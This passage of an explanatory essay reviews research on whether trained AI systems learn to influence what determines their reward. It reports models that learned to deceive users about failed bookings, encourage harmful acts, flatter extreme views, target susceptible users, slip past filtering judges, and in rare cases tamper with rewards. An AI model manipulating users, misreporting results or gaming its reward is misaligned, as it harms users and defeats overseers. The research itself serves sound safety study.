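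Hudson's remedy is to have several predictors compete and to subtract the others' average score from each one's score. Steering the decision-maker toward a predictable action then helps all the predictors equally, so none gains an advantage. The newspaper's influence canceled out in a similar way when training scored four answers against the same outcome and subtracted their average score from each.

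In a toy environment that rewarded manipulation, models trained with this competitive score did not become manipulative. Hudson also tested the score on a model that had already learned to manipulate, and it removed the behavior faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did. A manipulative habit can therefore persist, at least for a while, after it is no longer rewarded. The results support the argument that subtracting a shared score removes the incentive, but a toy environment can't show how well this would work for a large language model with real readers.

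### Chatbots rated by simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from the people they talked to. This raises the same question of whether a model would learn to influence what determines its reward, although the reward here was not forecasting accuracy.

The main learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, it conversed with another language model that played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those like the replies in the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely.

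| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Hiding the failure of a booking tool, which the user couldn't see | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Getting an undecided user to try something risky and enjoy it | To leave out the harmful consequences |
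| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The advice setting is the closest to the newspaper case, because the model's words changed the chance of an event and the event then affected the reward. The influence was also gradual. The simulation estimated how likely the user was to act and converted the estimate into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so a slightly more encouraging reply made the action slightly more likely. Ratings could also change by small amounts, since each was an average over the simulated user's possible scores.

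#### How the behavior changed over training

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations in the advice setting and in its tendency to flatter users' political views. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the model explored only through random variation in its replies. They suggest that KTO may be good at detecting how subtle changes in harmless replies improve the rating.

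Training in these experiments was unlikely to find a very rare reply by luck, because most runs sampled only 160 conversations per environment in each round. If the starting model gave a certain kind of reply in one conversation out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in those 160 was 80 percent. If it gave the reply once in a million conversations, the chance was about 1 in 6,000. The harmful replies therefore almost certainly developed from replies that the model already gave fairly often, or through a series of small changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count how often the starting model gave each kind of harmful reply.

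Learning would probably be slower in forecasting. A simulated user's rating measures the effect of a reply with little noise, so a system can learn which replies work from a handful of conversations. The newspaper's only feedback is whether a run happened, so the same learning would take thousands of forecasts.

#### When few users are susceptible

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also mixed in users who gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening when that share was even smaller.

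This supports the earlier point that a forecaster is less limited by having only a few questions it can influence if it can recognize them. The chatbot could tell from the text which users to target, and a forecaster might similarly learn which banks have nervous depositors.

In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the clues that identified them varied from test to test. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

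The model learned the harmful behavior faster when users were described by their favorite color than when they were described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful, so it tried fewer harmful replies. If they are right, this is a small example of the exploration gate, because safety training slowed the learning by making the rewarded behavior rarer, but didn't prevent it.

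### From borderline replies to harmful ones

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behavior by using other language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the remaining conversations were mostly borderline cases that the filtering models had classified as harmless, but the models trained on them still gave plainly harmful replies. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on mild versions of a behavior can produce severe ones, although the filtering models may have missed a few severe examples.

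In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by suggesting that the weather made the trip a bad idea. The judges had trouble recognizing this as harmful, even though they could see that the booking tool had failed. Removing one influential behavior therefore let the model learn a milder one that served the same purpose. Mixing in data from standard safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data.

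Denison and colleagues (2024) tested a longer progression in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the experiment used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks to see whether flattery could lead to tampering with the reward, and found tampering only in very rare cases. The two results are compatible, because tampering with a reward differs from flattery much more than a harmful reply differs from a borderline one. Even rare behavior can matter, because if easier tasks raised its frequency from once in a billion attempts to once in 10,000, further training could begin to reinforce it.

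The learned behavior also spread to new situations. Models trained on some topics in a setting behaved the same way on topics they hadn't seen, and a model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about failed bookings. That model may have learned a general habit of saying whatever earned a good rating. Or the new training may have weakened its earlier safety training, which would make several kinds of bad behavior more likely even if it had learned no such habit.

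The experiments have other limits. The error bars measure variation between sampled conversations, not between repeated training runs. Similar behavior appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. All of these models date from 2024, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. They didn't use real people, but cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

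The experiments also provided little evidence about long-term plans. Training became unstable with conversations of up to ten steps, and harmful behavior didn't increase much beyond the level with one or two steps. A chatbot that quickly learns to please a user therefore isn't evidence that a forecaster would learn to build trust for months before using that trust.

### Forecasts by language models

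Researchers have also studied language models that forecast real or simulated events, but those experiments test influence less directly. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training two 14-billion-parameter models on their own forecasts for resolved questions from Polymarket. The trained models were 7 to 10 percent more accurate than the original models and than copies trained on randomized outcomes. The comparison with the randomized copies helps to show that the improvement came from real information about events. But the questions had already resolved, so the models could not learn to influence the outcomes.

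In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), several copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, predicted the price in a simulated market, and their predictions moved that price. At one point all the agents forecast higher prices, and the price rose. One agent then made a lower forecast that was still above the current price, and the price rose more slowly. The forecasts influenced the price gradually, and each agent contributed only part of that influence.

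The agents' written reasoning shows that they mostly followed trends, expecting a rising price to keep rising. Their forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, but this isn't evidence that they had learned to exploit their influence. An agent that extended recent prices without knowing that its forecast affected them would have had the same effect.

A model can also change when it is retrained on outcomes that its own predictions affected. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting when a prediction changes its own outcome, cites research in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions. The model's false positive rate rose after it was retrained on the resulting data. This feedback can do harm even if the model hasn't learned that influencing people improves its score.

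The five-outcome simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues involved no training. The best-scoring forecasts had an average error of 0.10, as noted earlier, but the median was 0.076 and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.152 away from the self-consistent one. A system that learned from noisy outcomes might get close to the best-scoring forecast or never move toward it.

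### Did any experiment isolate the shape of the influence?

The comparisons by Krueger, Williams, Oesterheld and their colleagues don't show whether gradual influence is easier to learn than all-or-nothing influence of the same size. Krueger and colleagues varied how quickly the news site's users changed. They found similar results as long as loyalty changed faster than interests, and they conjecture that interests must change smoothly for selection to exploit the drift. But faster change also means more influence, so this test varied the size of the influence as well as its speed. Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users, and Oesterheld and colleagues varied the slope of a straight line.

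Comparing one experiment with another doesn't solve the problem. The prediction test had a threshold and the news site didn't, but the two experiments also used different learners, rewards and numbers of rounds.

A simulated newspaper would allow a fairer test. One version would use the fairly calm readers from the earlier examples, with p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q, so the best forecast would lower the expected loss by 0.0005. In the other, the chance of a run would be 30 percent for any forecast of at least 20 percent, and 28.25 percent for any lower forecast. The best forecast would be just below 20 percent and would also lower the expected loss by 0.0005.

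With the same policy gradient, a starting forecast of 30 percent and a fixed spread of 5 points, the theory predicts that the first system would settle at about 27.5 percent and the second at about 29.2 percent. At the learning rate used earlier, ten runs of 200,000 forecasts for each system should be enough to show the difference. With a spread of 2 points, the first system should still move toward 27.5 percent, but with much more noise, and the second should stay at 30 percent.
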